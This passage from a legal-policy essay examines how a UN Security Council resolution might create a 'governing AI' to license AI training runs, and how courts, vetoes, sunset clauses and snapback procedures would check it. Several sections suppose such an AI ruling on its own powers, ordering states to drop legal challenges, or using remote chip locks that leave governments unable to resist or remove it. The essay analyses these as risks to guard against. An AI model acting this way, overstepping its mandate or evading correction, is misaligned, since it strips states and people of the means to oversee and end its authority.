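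The most complete argument against judicial review is in *Dissenting Opinion of President Schwebel*, by Stephen Schwebel, the court's president, who wanted to stop the case in 1998. He accepted that the law binds the Council but called it "a monumental non sequitur" to conclude that the court may enforce that law. He wrote that many legal systems rely instead on an organ's self-restraint or on another political body. He argued that if the court could overrule the Council, it would take over the primary responsibility for peace that the Charter gives to the Council. He also doubted that Stalin, who wanted the widest possible veto in 1945, would have agreed to a court with that power.

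Schwebel is convincing about what the great powers intended. He is less convincing about what a judge should do when a case properly before the court depends on whether a resolution is valid, because a judge who applies the resolution without examining its validity has assumed it is valid.

### What Article 103 can and cannot override

A governing AI would rely heavily on Article 103, which gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties, since orders to close or inspect data centres could clash with trade and investment treaties. Orakhelashvili points out two conditions. The resolution must itself comply with the Charter, because Article 103 cannot validate a decision that the Charter forbids. The Council must also have meant to displace the other rule, and the text must show that intention.

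In paragraph 7 of resolution 748, the UN Security Council (1992) expressly called on all states to apply the sanctions against Libya regardless of rights under any international agreement, or under any contract, licence or permit granted before 15 April 1992. A resolution on AI would need similar wording, because a large data centre depends on electricity contracts, building permits and leases at least as much as on the treaties that Article 103 covers.

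### Why companies can usually ignore a resolution until a law exists

In the next paragraph of resolution 748, the Council asked states to report within weeks on what they had done to meet their obligations. It had to ask because in most countries a company can legally ignore a resolution until the government puts it into national law.

*Diggs v. Richardson* (1976) is the standard American example. The Council had called on states to avoid dealings that would recognise South Africa's rule over Namibia. Charles Diggs, a member of Congress, and others sued the Secretary of Commerce to stop the American government from dealing with South Africa over imports of Namibian sealskins. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them. The judges said that even if the resolution bound the United States, it gave citizens no rights they could enforce in court without an act of Congress. They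 thought the resolution was addressed to governments and left governments to decide how to carry it out.

A company resisting a resolution would be in a better position than Diggs, who wanted the government to obey one, because officials could not fine the company without a legal basis. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 supplies some of that basis by letting the president carry out Article 41 measures through restrictions on economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals. Those words do not easily cover stopping an American company from training a model in Texas, so the narrow mandate would probably need a new act of Congress.

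Congress could also refuse to carry out the resolution, or pass a law that conflicts with it. In 1971 it allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite the Council's sanctions on Rhodesia. Diggs sued over that too, and the same appeals court held in 1972 that Congress had the power under American law to break the country's treaty obligations. The United States was still in breach of the Charter, but American courts could not stop it.

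### Kadi, Nada and Al-Dulimi

European courts have gone further by ruling against the national or EU measures that carry out a resolution, without invalidating the resolution itself. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee on al-Qaeda and the Taliban listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the EU froze his assets by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence. A lower EU court rejected his challenge in 2005. It would test the resolutions only against jus cogens, and it thought that being able to ask the committee to re-examine his case gave him enough protection.

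The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that judgment in September 2008. It held that every EU regulation must respect the fundamental rights guaranteed by EU law, even when the regulation copies a Security Council decision. The court found that the regulation had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective judicial protection and to property. It annulled the regulation as it applied to him but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix the violations. The court said its ruling did not challenge the resolution's priority in international law.

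The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 the same court ruled for him a second time. It required the authorities to support at least one of their stated reasons with enough evidence for a judge to check, and they had not. By then the Council had created an independent Ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from the list, partly because of pressure from such cases. The committee had already removed Kadi in 2012.

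Youssef Nada's case concerned a travel ban. Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. After the committee listed him, Switzerland banned him from entering or crossing its territory, and for about six years he could hardly leave the enclave, even to see doctors. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 after finding no grounds to charge him, but Switzerland did not tell the committee until 2009.

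The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Nada v. Switzerland (2012) that Switzerland had violated Youssef Nada's right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy when it applied Security Council sanctions to him. The judges found that the sanctions resolutions left Switzerland some freedom in how to apply them and that it had not used that freedom to reduce the harm. Since they saw no unavoidable conflict, they did not have to decide whether Article 103 of the UN Charter placed the resolutions above the European Convention on Human Rights.

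In *Al-Dulimi* (2016) the Council's instructions were much stricter. Resolution 1483 required states to immediately freeze the assets of senior figures from Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a fund for rebuilding Iraq. The sanctions committee believed that Khalaf Al-Dulimi had managed money for the Iraqi secret services, and it listed him and his Panamanian company, Montana Management. The Swiss courts refused to examine whether the listing was justified. The European Court of Human Rights held that this refusal violated the right to a fair hearing. It reasoned that unless a resolution clearly excludes such review, courts must presume that the Council did not intend to make states violate human rights. National courts must therefore at least check that a listing is not arbitrary.

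Montana Management's part in that victory matters for AI developers because it shows that a company can use the same argument. A licensing AI might not easily meet some of the courts' requirements. An order that gave only a risk score would probably fail the 2013 test in Kadi, since a judge could not check the score without the evidence behind it. The reasons and hearing already suggested for the narrow mandate would help if the reasons came with supporting records.

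### The African refusal of 1998

States can also simply refuse to comply. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity (OAU), which had more than fifty members, decided that its members would stop complying with the sanctions on Libya from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. It exempted humanitarian and religious flights at once. Its legal reasons, which Orakhelashvili quotes, were that the resolutions violated the Charter's rules on abstaining from votes, settling disputes peacefully and referring legal disputes to the International Court of Justice. It also cited the losses the sanctions had caused in Libya and elsewhere in Africa.

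The African states' legal reasons for refusing to obey the sanctions were fairly weak. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, but the Council had imposed the sanctions under Chapter VII. The refusal was more effective politically. In August the United States and Britain offered a trial in the Netherlands, and the Council suspended the sanctions when the suspects arrived the next April. Support for the sanctions had been fading for other reasons too, so the refusal was probably one cause among several. The Council did not punish the African states.

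Scholars disagree about whether such disobedience can be lawful. Orakhelashvili argues that it must be, since states gave the Council limited powers and the limits would mean nothing if nobody could act on them. Without regular judicial review, he sees refusal by states as the only regular remedy. Bohdan Winiarski, the court's president, argued similarly in his *Certain Expenses* dissent that the injured state itself must reject an act it considers void. Antonios Tzanakopoulos, in *Disobeying the Security Council* (2011), instead defends refusal as a countermeasure, a normally illegal step that a state may take to make a wrongdoer comply with the law again.

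The obvious objection to letting each state decide whether sanctions are lawful is that every government under sanctions believes they are not, so Article 25 would bind only states willing to comply. Orakhelashvili replies that states have refused in practice and collective security has survived, but one episode that ended in an acceptable compromise does not prove much. His argument that the Council's powers are limited is better, but it justifies refusal only when the Council has plainly exceeded them, and a state that misjudges this has broken the Charter. Refusal is easier to defend when many states act together and in public and offer to accept an impartial ruling, and the OAU did most of this.

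### When a state, a company and a court each say no

Suppose the AI, acting under the narrow mandate, orders a government to stop a company's training run, but the government thinks the run is below the threshold.

The government could write to the Council, give its measurements and let the training continue. It could not sue the AI or the UN at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there. It could sue another state that retaliated against it, but only if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction, for example in a trade treaty. Libya filed its case 28 days before the Council adopted resolution 748, and the 1998 ruling relied heavily on the filing date. A government that objected to an AI's order would lack that advantage, because the resolution would already be in force when it sued.

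In the meantime the Council would act as judge, and members who believed the government's figures could simply withhold their votes for sanctions.

The company would have to start in its own country's courts, because it cannot sue at the International Court of Justice and the UN has immunity in national courts. It might win quickly if its country had passed no law on training runs. If there was such a law, the company would challenge the regulator's decision. In the EU it could demand reasons and evidence, as Kadi did, and elsewhere in Europe it could argue that the order was arbitrary. A court in another part of the world might refuse to review the order at all. The English Court of Appeal took that approach to Council resolutions in 2006, though Orakhelashvili says no rule of international law stops national judges from examining them.

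A judge who agreed with the company would quash the regulator's decision, but the AI's order would still bind the state. The government would then be obliged to do something its own courts had forbidden, and a state cannot use its own laws as an excuse under international law. Britain faced a similar conflict in 2010, when its Supreme Court quashed rules freezing the assets of terrorist suspects. Ministers had made the rules to carry out Council resolutions, but the court held that Parliament had not clearly authorised such severe measures. Parliament resolved the conflict within days by restoring most of the powers by statute.

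A fast ruling matters more for AI than it did for frozen bank accounts, because a large training run may take only a few months. If a judge suspends the order while the case continues, the company may finish the model before the ruling. If the judge leaves the order in force, as the European court did for three months in Kadi, the company may lose its computing time even if it wins. The founding resolution could reduce this problem by requiring states to offer a rapid hearing, with the run paused for a few weeks at most.

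The broad mandate would make each refusal riskier, because the AI could respond with sanctions. But those sanctions would also depend on other countries obeying. One small country would probably give in, whereas fifty countries acting together, or two or three that produce most of the world's advanced chips, could make the order unenforceable.

### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would be the best way to get a general answer on whether the resolution is lawful. Under Article 96, the General Assembly or the Council may ask the court any legal question, and even Schwebel accepted that the court may assess resolutions when it gives an opinion. States and companies cannot ask, so objectors would need to win a vote in one of those two bodies. The Council appears to have requested only one opinion, on Namibia. A permanent member that liked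 the AI would probably try to veto another request from the Council, but it could not veto one from the Assembly.

The judges of the International Court of Justice might be willing to rule on whether the resolution is lawful. In his own dissent from the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, Judge Weeramantry wrote that even if the Council had expressly endorsed their use, the court would remain "the ultimate authority on questions of legality" (quoted in *The International Court of Justice and the Security Council*, 1997).

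The International Court of Justice took seven months to give its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, which was fast, and about a year to give its opinion on Namibia. An opinion could settle whether the Council may create a governing AI, but it would come too late to help with an individual order from the AI. It would be more useful before the Council votes, while the drafters could still change the text.

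An advisory opinion would not bind anyone either. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay after *Certain Expenses*. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than two years' contributions and should have lost its vote in the Assembly under the Charter. The Assembly held almost no votes in that year's session to avoid a confrontation, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty. An opinion against the broad mandate would, however, give states that wanted to disobey a much better reason than their own judgment.

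### Could the resolution keep judges out?

The Council has blocked lawsuits before. In 1993 it told states to make sure Libya could not claim compensation for contracts the sanctions had disrupted. Resolution 1483 made Iraqi oil immune from legal proceedings until the end of 2007. A resolution on AI could similarly forbid courts to hear challenges to the AI's orders.

At the European Court of Human Rights, such a clause would remove the presumption that helped Al-Dulimi, and the judges would have to choose between the European Convention and Article 103 of the UN Charter. In the EU it might change little, because the ruling in Kadi rests on the EU's own constitutional principles, which no outside treaty can set aside. American judges would look first at what Congress had enacted. The clause could not stop the General Assembly from requesting an advisory opinion, because Article 96 of the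 Charter grants that right and the Security Council cannot repeal it.

A ban on lawsuits would be easier to defend if the resolution offered a substitute. The lower court in Kadi treated access to a court as part of jus cogens but said that the right could have limits, and it accepted a very modest substitute. An independent panel with access to the AI's records would be a far better one, and the narrow mandate could easily include it. Without any substitute, judges would be more likely to find that the Council had violated a higher rule, and governments would have an excuse to disobey.

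### An AI that rules on its own powers

In *Certain Expenses*, the International Court of Justice said that each organ must determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least". Supporters of the broad mandate could cite this statement to defend the AI's power to judge its own authority. But the Court was discussing organs whose powers come directly from the Charter, and its qualification means that an organ's initial decision may not be final.

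The AI's rulings on its own powers would therefore have no special legal force. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on them, national judges could decline to follow them and states could refuse to comply. These checks all come after the AI has issued an order, and they depend on people willing to defy it. The AI might also order governments to remove a case from their courts or not to request an opinion. An order not to request an opinion would be void, because the AI could not have a power over the Assembly or the Court that the Council itself lacks. An order to remove a case would be harder to dismiss, because the Council has itself told states to bar certain claims.

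A drafter could avoid most of this by having a panel of independent judges settle disputes over the mandate. If a government claimed that an order fell outside the mandate, the order would lapse unless the panel confirmed within, say, fourteen days that the AI had the power to make it. The panel could do this without understanding the whole model. Under the narrow mandate, it would mostly have to check the size of a training run against a limit the Council had published. Under the broad mandate, it would have to decide whether a matter was relevant to peace, and the resolution would give it no standard for deciding that.

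## The veto and control by five states

Any one of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto the resolution. Each could also veto later decisions on the AI's mandate, the enforcement of its orders and its removal.

### Four votes

One permanent member can veto the founding resolution, and any seven members can defeat it by withholding their votes. The same rule applies to amendments. Suppose developers learn to build dangerous systems with a tenth of the computing power, so that these systems fall below the narrow mandate's threshold. Lowering the threshold would take a new resolution, and a permanent member whose companies were good at small training runs might veto it. The AI would then keep licensing large runs but have no authority over the smaller ones that now mattered most.

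A permanent member could protect itself by vetoing enforcement. Under the narrow mandate only the Council can impose sanctions, and the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not cover Chapter VII. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. When Nicaragua asked the Council that October to call for full compliance, eleven members voted in favour, but the United States vetoed the resolution. An AI that ordered the United States or China to stop a training run would be in the court's position, because its order would be binding but the state could veto enforcement.

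The last vote is the one to end the mandate. The table shows who can block each decision, with renewal listed separately because it is needed only if the resolution has a sunset clause.

| Vote | Who can block it without a sunset clause | Who can block it with one | Result of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the mandate | One permanent member, or any seven members | The same | The AI gets no authority |
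| Amending it | One permanent member, or any seven members | The same | The old terms stay in force |
| Imposing sanctions on a state that disobeys (narrow mandate) | One permanent member, or any seven members | The same | The order still binds, but the Council does not enforce it |
| Ending the mandate early | One permanent member, or any seven members | The same | The AI keeps its authority, at most until the end date if there is one |
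| Renewing the mandate | No vote takes place | One permanent member, or any seven members | The mandate ends |

Under the broad mandate, the AI orders sanctions itself, so there is no enforcement vote to veto. Under the narrow mandate, one permanent member could also veto an attempt to overrule an individual order.

### The reverse veto

*The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*, a 1993 article by the American lawyer David Caron, uses the term "reverse veto" for a permanent member's power to keep an existing measure in force by vetoing its termination. The drafters of the Charter gave the great powers a veto so that the Council could not act against their will. When a measure has no end date, a permanent member can use its veto to keep the Council acting against the will of nearly everyone else.

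Caron wrote while Iraq was under a trade embargo. The Council had imposed it in August 1990 to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and kept most of it after the war to make Iraq disarm. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or end the sanctions, which had done great harm to ordinary Iraqis. The United States and Britain would not agree, so the embargo lasted until May 2003, after they had invaded Iraq and removed the government it was aimed at.

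States sometimes argue that a measure has ended automatically because it has achieved its purpose. Britain took that view of the sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in December 1979, once the colony had returned to British authority, and lifted its own sanctions days before the Council voted to end them. African governments objected that only the Council could end the sanctions. Britain's argument would be hard to use against the broad mandate, because nobody could ever declare the task of maintaining peace complete.

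The broad mandate would therefore be very hard to end. If the AI's orders on chips and energy happened to favour one permanent member, that state could veto every attempt to remove the AI, even if the other 192 states wanted it gone after ten years. The favoured state could keep the AI in office on its own, though it would not control it, and the AI's other supporters would not need to persuade anyone else.

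A sunset clause reverses this, because one permanent member can then block renewal. In February 1999, China vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia. China said the region was stable enough, but most diplomats linked the veto to Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan a month earlier. Fighting broke out in Macedonia two years later.

The sanctions on North Korea show both effects. They have no end date, but the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored them had to be renewed about once a year. The panel had been reporting on evidence of arms transfers from North Korea to Russia, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed its renewal. The panel closed the next month. The sanctions stayed in force because Russia could not repeal them alone.

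The narrow mandate has the same weakness as the panel. An AI that withdrew a licence from a leading Chinese or American company in the fourth year of its mandate might not have that mandate renewed after the fifth. Whoever ran it would therefore have a reason to be lenient with the five permanent members as the renewal date approached. A permanent member could also use the renewal to bargain for something unrelated, as the United States did in 2002 when it held up renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia to obtain immunity for its peacekeepers.

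Even so, the sunset clause is the better choice. Governments can still regulate AI through national law or a new treaty if a permanent member ends a useful licensing scheme for selfish reasons, but if one keeps a harmful AI in authority, their only lawful remedy is to argue that the resolution was invalid. A drafter could also limit the damage by giving the AI's powers and the states' duties separate expiry dates. National licensing could then continue after the AI's mandate lapsed, much as the North Korean sanctions continued after their panel ended.

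### Where the five stood in late 2026

All five permanent members spoke at the Council's meeting on AI safety on 23 September 2026, and they disagreed about almost everything a governing AI would need.

The United States was the most opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. Both mandates are plainly global governance, and most of the companies that the narrow one would license are American.

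China's position leaves only slightly more room for agreement. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A licensing body could restrict such models before release, so China would probably want to know who had built the AI and who would update it before considering any such scheme.

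Britain wants rules too, but through the G20 group of large economies. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the meeting that Britain will seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the group in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, repeated that he wanted a G20 deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants countries to accept the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The G20 cannot legally bind its members. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain also needs the support of the United States and China, as a Council resolution would.

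France's foreign minister, Barrot, went furthest. He compared AI to atomic energy and said that the international community "must now regulate AI". 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency, add that he urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen supervision and set up a global governance mechanism. He also said that AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them. His position supports something like the narrow mandate's licences, but gives little support to letting an AI issue them.

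Russia objected to using the Security Council as the forum. Alexander Repkin, its deputy ambassador, said that Western countries were over-represented on the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, while the voices of Africa, Asia and Latin America would hardly be heard. According to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, he said that AI-assisted cyberattacks belong in a UN process on information security, and autonomous weapons in an expert group in Geneva, which had agreed a report by consensus earlier that month. He also said that each state should decide for itself what human control of AI requires, and that any wider dialogue should be between states, open to all of them and based on consensus.

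A year earlier another Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Council that a race between rivals to develop AI might create existential risks for humanity, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. But Russia prefers to work on AI in the General Assembly. In November 2026 one of its diplomats announced that an Assembly committee had approved a Russian-backed resolution on AI despite Western resistance, according to RT's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026). Repkin's complaint about representation is fair, but he represents a state with a veto, and requiring consensus among all states would in effect also give a veto to the 188 UN members that lack one.

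### The American and Chinese arrangement on incidents

The United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from a licensing scheme, made the most practical progress in 2026. After a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

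The United States and China planned to use their November dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said beforehand that the two countries would keep competing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met there, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

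None of this gives anyone authority over either country. An alert channel lets each government decide what to tell the other, and the military understanding, if Bessent described it accurately, leaves decisions to people. But this does show that the two governments can agree on AI when the commitment is narrow, benefits both and doesn't require either to obey an outsider.

### What this means for the two mandates

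All five permanent members would probably veto the broad mandate. The United States and Russia reject far weaker arrangements, China wants countries to choose their own technology, and Britain's main principle is that humans stay in control. France wants a governance mechanism, but nothing Barrot said suggests he would put an AI above governments, including his own.

The narrow mandate might win French and British support if people issued the licences and an AI only advised them. As drafted, it would almost certainly fail, because American opposition alone is enough to block it. The permanent members are also developing military AI, and the Center on International Cooperation expects them to resist rules on it. They would probably insist on exempting their armed forces, which would leave some of the most dangerous systems outside the scheme.

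A more basic difficulty is that limits on AI would constrain permanent members more than the Council's terrorism resolutions did. Most of the new work under resolutions 1373 and 1540 fell on other governments, and resolution 1540 did not restrict official arsenals. A limit on the largest training runs would fall mainly on the United States and China. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member, and these two would be voting for a regulator whose main job was to regulate their own companies.

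Positions can change quickly after a disaster, as they did in September 2001, but a resolution is more likely to begin with an agreement made outside the Council. The permanent members, Germany and the European Union negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the Council endorsed it six days later. If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI training runs, a resolution could extend those limits to the other 191 member states, which would have very little say over the terms.

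### The snapback on Iran

The resolution that endorsed the Iran deal, number 2231, also contains the most ingenious way round the veto that the Council has tried. The deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The drafters therefore wrote a procedure, known as the snapback, under which the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off:

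1. Any country that was party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions.
3. If it adopted none, the earlier sanctions came back automatically.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution in step 2. This is consistent with the Charter's voting rule, because all five permanent members voted for the procedure in 2015 and what happened later carried out that decision. Russia and China kept the power to protect themselves but gave up their power to protect Iran, which shows that permanent members will sometimes agree in advance to limit their use of the veto.

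States then disagreed over who could start the procedure. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but hardly any other government applied them.

Britain, France and Germany had a much better claim when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025, since they were still in the deal and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond its limits. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received four votes, five short of the nine it needed, so no veto was needed to block it. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned that weekend. Iran, Russia and China said the notification was invalid because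 the three European states had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. In October they declared that the whole resolution had expired on its original end date.

The Europeans had the better legal case, because the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran was in serious breach. But two permanent members refused to recognise the result, and no court had jurisdiction to settle the dispute. A snapback can get a measure past the veto, but powerful states may still refuse to comply with it.

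A resolution on AI could use the same device. If a state notified the Council that the AI had exceeded its mandate, the AI's authority would lapse after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue it. The drafter would need to specify who may send the notice, because if every state could, the AI might lose its authority within about a month. The resolution would also need to specify what evidence the notice must contain and who decides whether it is valid. The disputes of 2020 and 2025 were about these three points.

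### Setting the end conditions in advance

A mandate that renews every five years unless the Council votes to stop it is effectively a mandate without an end date, and it has the same reverse veto, in which one permanent member can block termination. If the mandate instead expires unless the Council renews it, one permanent member can end it by vetoing renewal. A good design would fall between the two, so that ending the AI's mandate took more than one state's opposition but less than a Council decision, which requires nine votes and no veto.

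Caron suggested dealing with the reverse veto in the original resolution by adding a time limit or a special voting rule for ending the measure. The Council probably cannot exempt a future substantive decision from the veto, because Article 27 sets its voting rules and only a Charter amendment can change them. It can, however, decide in advance that the mandate will end when a particular event occurs, such as a written objection from any seven Council members or a request from two thirds of the General Assembly.

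The Bosnian peace settlement provides a precedent. In November 1995 the Council suspended its sanctions on Yugoslavia. The sanctions would return five days after either the civilian official in charge of the settlement or the commander of the international force reported a serious violation, unless the Council decided otherwise. Either official could therefore start a legal change that the Council could stop only with nine votes and no veto.

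An opponent might call this a disguised change to the voting rule. That objection is weaker when the condition ends an AI's powers than when it imposes sanctions, because ending the mandate only restores the freedom states had before. All five permanent members would also have accepted the condition, or at least not voted against it. For the narrow mandate, a five-year limit with early termination if seven members object would work fairly well. It would remove the reverse veto before the end date, though a single permanent member could still block renewal.

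Permanent members might not like giving up their veto over the AI's removal. In return, they would gain protection against an AI that another permanent member wanted to keep, and each would have to guess whether the veto or the protection mattered more.

### Promises not to veto

The permanent members could also promise not to use their vetoes on AI. France and Mexico proposed something similar for mass atrocities in 2015, and more than 100 states have supported the idea. A separate code of conduct from the same year asks every state to vote for credible action against genocide and other atrocities. France and Britain have signed it, but China, Russia and the United States have not. Neither France nor Britain has vetoed anything since 1989, so they gave up little by signing it.

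Such promises are political. A government could perhaps make a legally binding one, since the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France was bound by its public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests. But a veto cast in breach of a binding promise would still count under Article 27. The resolution would fail, though other states could complain or take countermeasures.

Since April 2022, the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it, and the state that cast the veto may explain itself. The debate might embarrass a government that used its veto to keep an unpopular AI in power, though Russia and the United States have both continued to use the veto under the new rule.

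### Uniting for Peace and Charter reform

In 1950, the General Assembly adopted a procedure called Uniting for Peace for cases where a veto blocks the Council. Any nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can use it to call the Assembly into an emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call a session is procedural, so no member can veto it. In February 2022, Russia voted against a session on its invasion of Ukraine, but the Assembly met anyway. On 2 March, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its forces, but Russia did not comply.

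That vote shows the procedure's limit as a basis for a governing AI. The Assembly can only recommend, and the judges in *Certain Expenses* said only the Council can require coercive enforcement. The Assembly could still create an AI body with weaker functions. In December 2016, after Russia had blocked the Council on Syria several times, the Assembly set up an office to collect evidence of crimes there. Russia said this exceeded the Assembly's powers, but the office has supported investigations in many national courts. An AI set up in the same way could inspect data centres in countries that let it in, and it could publish its assessments. It would not be a governing AI, because governments would be free to ignore its advice.

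The Assembly could also recommend that states stop obeying a governing AI, and no permanent member could block it. The recommendation would not cancel states' duties under the Council's resolution, but if 141 states voted for it, refusing to obey would be much easier to defend in public.

A Charter amendment would be the proper way to remove the veto, but all five permanent members would have to ratify it. They may still ratify an amendment they did not vote for. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council, France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all four had ratified the change by 1965. That amendment, however, left their vetoes in place. At San Francisco in 1945, Australia proposed limiting the veto's use in the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The American senator Tom Connally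 had told the smaller states that they could defeat the veto if they wanted, but that they would be tearing up the Charter, and he tore up a copy to illustrate this.

### Is control by five states fair?

Five of the UN's 193 members could decide whether the AI existed, what it regulated and when it stopped operating. About three quarters of the world's people live in the other 188, and none of the five is in Africa or Latin America. The narrow mandate would place the same legal duty on everyone, but enforcement would be unequal. The Council could impose sanctions on Brazil for ignoring an order to stop a training run, whereas Russia could veto sanctions against itself or a friendly government.

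The permanent members could also write their advantage into the rules. They might set the threshold just above the size of their own companies' current training runs, so that the licences mainly slowed down newcomers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the same five states a similar advantage by recognising only them as nuclear powers. Most other governments accepted this partly because the five promised to work towards disarmament, and have complained for decades about the lack of progress.

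Defenders of the arrangement answer that power matters more than equality if the scheme is to work. An AI regulator that the United States and China rejected would have little to regulate, since most of the largest training runs take place in those two countries. This is a good reason to give them a large say, but not to give five countries a veto. A body designed now to govern AI would not choose its veto holders from the victors of the Second World War. Russia is not a leading developer of AI, while Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are essential to making advanced chips and have no permanent seat.

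The ten elected members have some power too. The permanent five need the votes of at least four of them to adopt a resolution, so any seven can defeat one. But this collective veto is weakened because elected members often depend on the great powers for aid or protection. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 per cent on average when it joins the Council. And although seven elected members can block the AI's appointment, they cannot protect themselves once it is in office, because a single permanent member can veto their attempt to end its mandate.

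A third defence is that the veto restrains abuse. Without it, any nine Council members could put an AI in charge of everyone, but the veto means they also need the support, or at least the abstention, of five powerful states that are often hostile to one another. This requirement is valuable for such a dangerous decision. However, it protects other countries mainly when a permanent member happens to share their interests. It also protects them only when the resolution is adopted or renewed, because any permanent member can also veto corrections in between.

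The fairness objection gives states a reason to distrust the result, but it does not make either mandate unlawful, since the Charter gives the five their vetoes and every member accepted this on joining. If the other 188 members saw the scheme as belonging to five governments, it would have trouble getting them to pass the laws and admit the inspectors it needed. The clause allowing seven objections to end a mandate early would answer part of the complaint, and a General Assembly vote endorsing the scheme before the Council acted would answer a little more.

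### An AI that no longer needs the Council

Technology might change the enforcement part of the problem. If every advanced chip contained a lock that the governing AI could close remotely, the AI could stop an unlicensed training run in California as easily as one in Luxembourg. An American veto of sanctions would make no difference, and the permanent members would lose their immunity from the rule.

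The broad mandate would already leave a permanent member with no sanctions vote to veto. That state and its trading partners could still ignore the AI's orders, but the locks would make this much harder.

With the locks in place, governments would no longer vote on whether to enforce an order, but a permanent member could still veto a resolution to take away the AI's powers. If fourteen members wanted to end the mandate and one permanent member refused, the other fourteen could no longer respond by disobeying the AI's orders.

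Some states would also gain a new form of control. A handful of companies, and the governments that regulate them, would have to design and install the locks and keep the system supplied with electricity and updates. A government that could alter the locks would have something close to a veto without needing a seat on the Council. Equality before the AI would last only as long as these governments did not interfere with the system. If the AI could prevent them from interfering, no one else could interfere either.

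The enforcement vote is unfair, but it lets people decide whether enforcing an order is worth the harm. They may block an order for a bad reason, such as protecting a national champion, or for a good one, such as noticing that the AI has mistaken a hospital's computers for an illegal training run. Removing the vote would prevent both, so the founding resolution should keep it when it could reduce the unfairness in another way.

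The resolution could, for example, set consequences in advance. If a panel of independent judges found that a state had defied a valid order, all members would have to stop supplying that state with advanced chips after sixty days, unless the Council decided otherwise. As with the snapback, a permanent member could not protect itself by vetoing the penalty. People would still decide whether a violation had occurred, and the Council would have two months to find a better solution. The permanent members would have to accept this rule when they adopted the resolution, and the similar rule they accepted in 2015 applied only to Iran.
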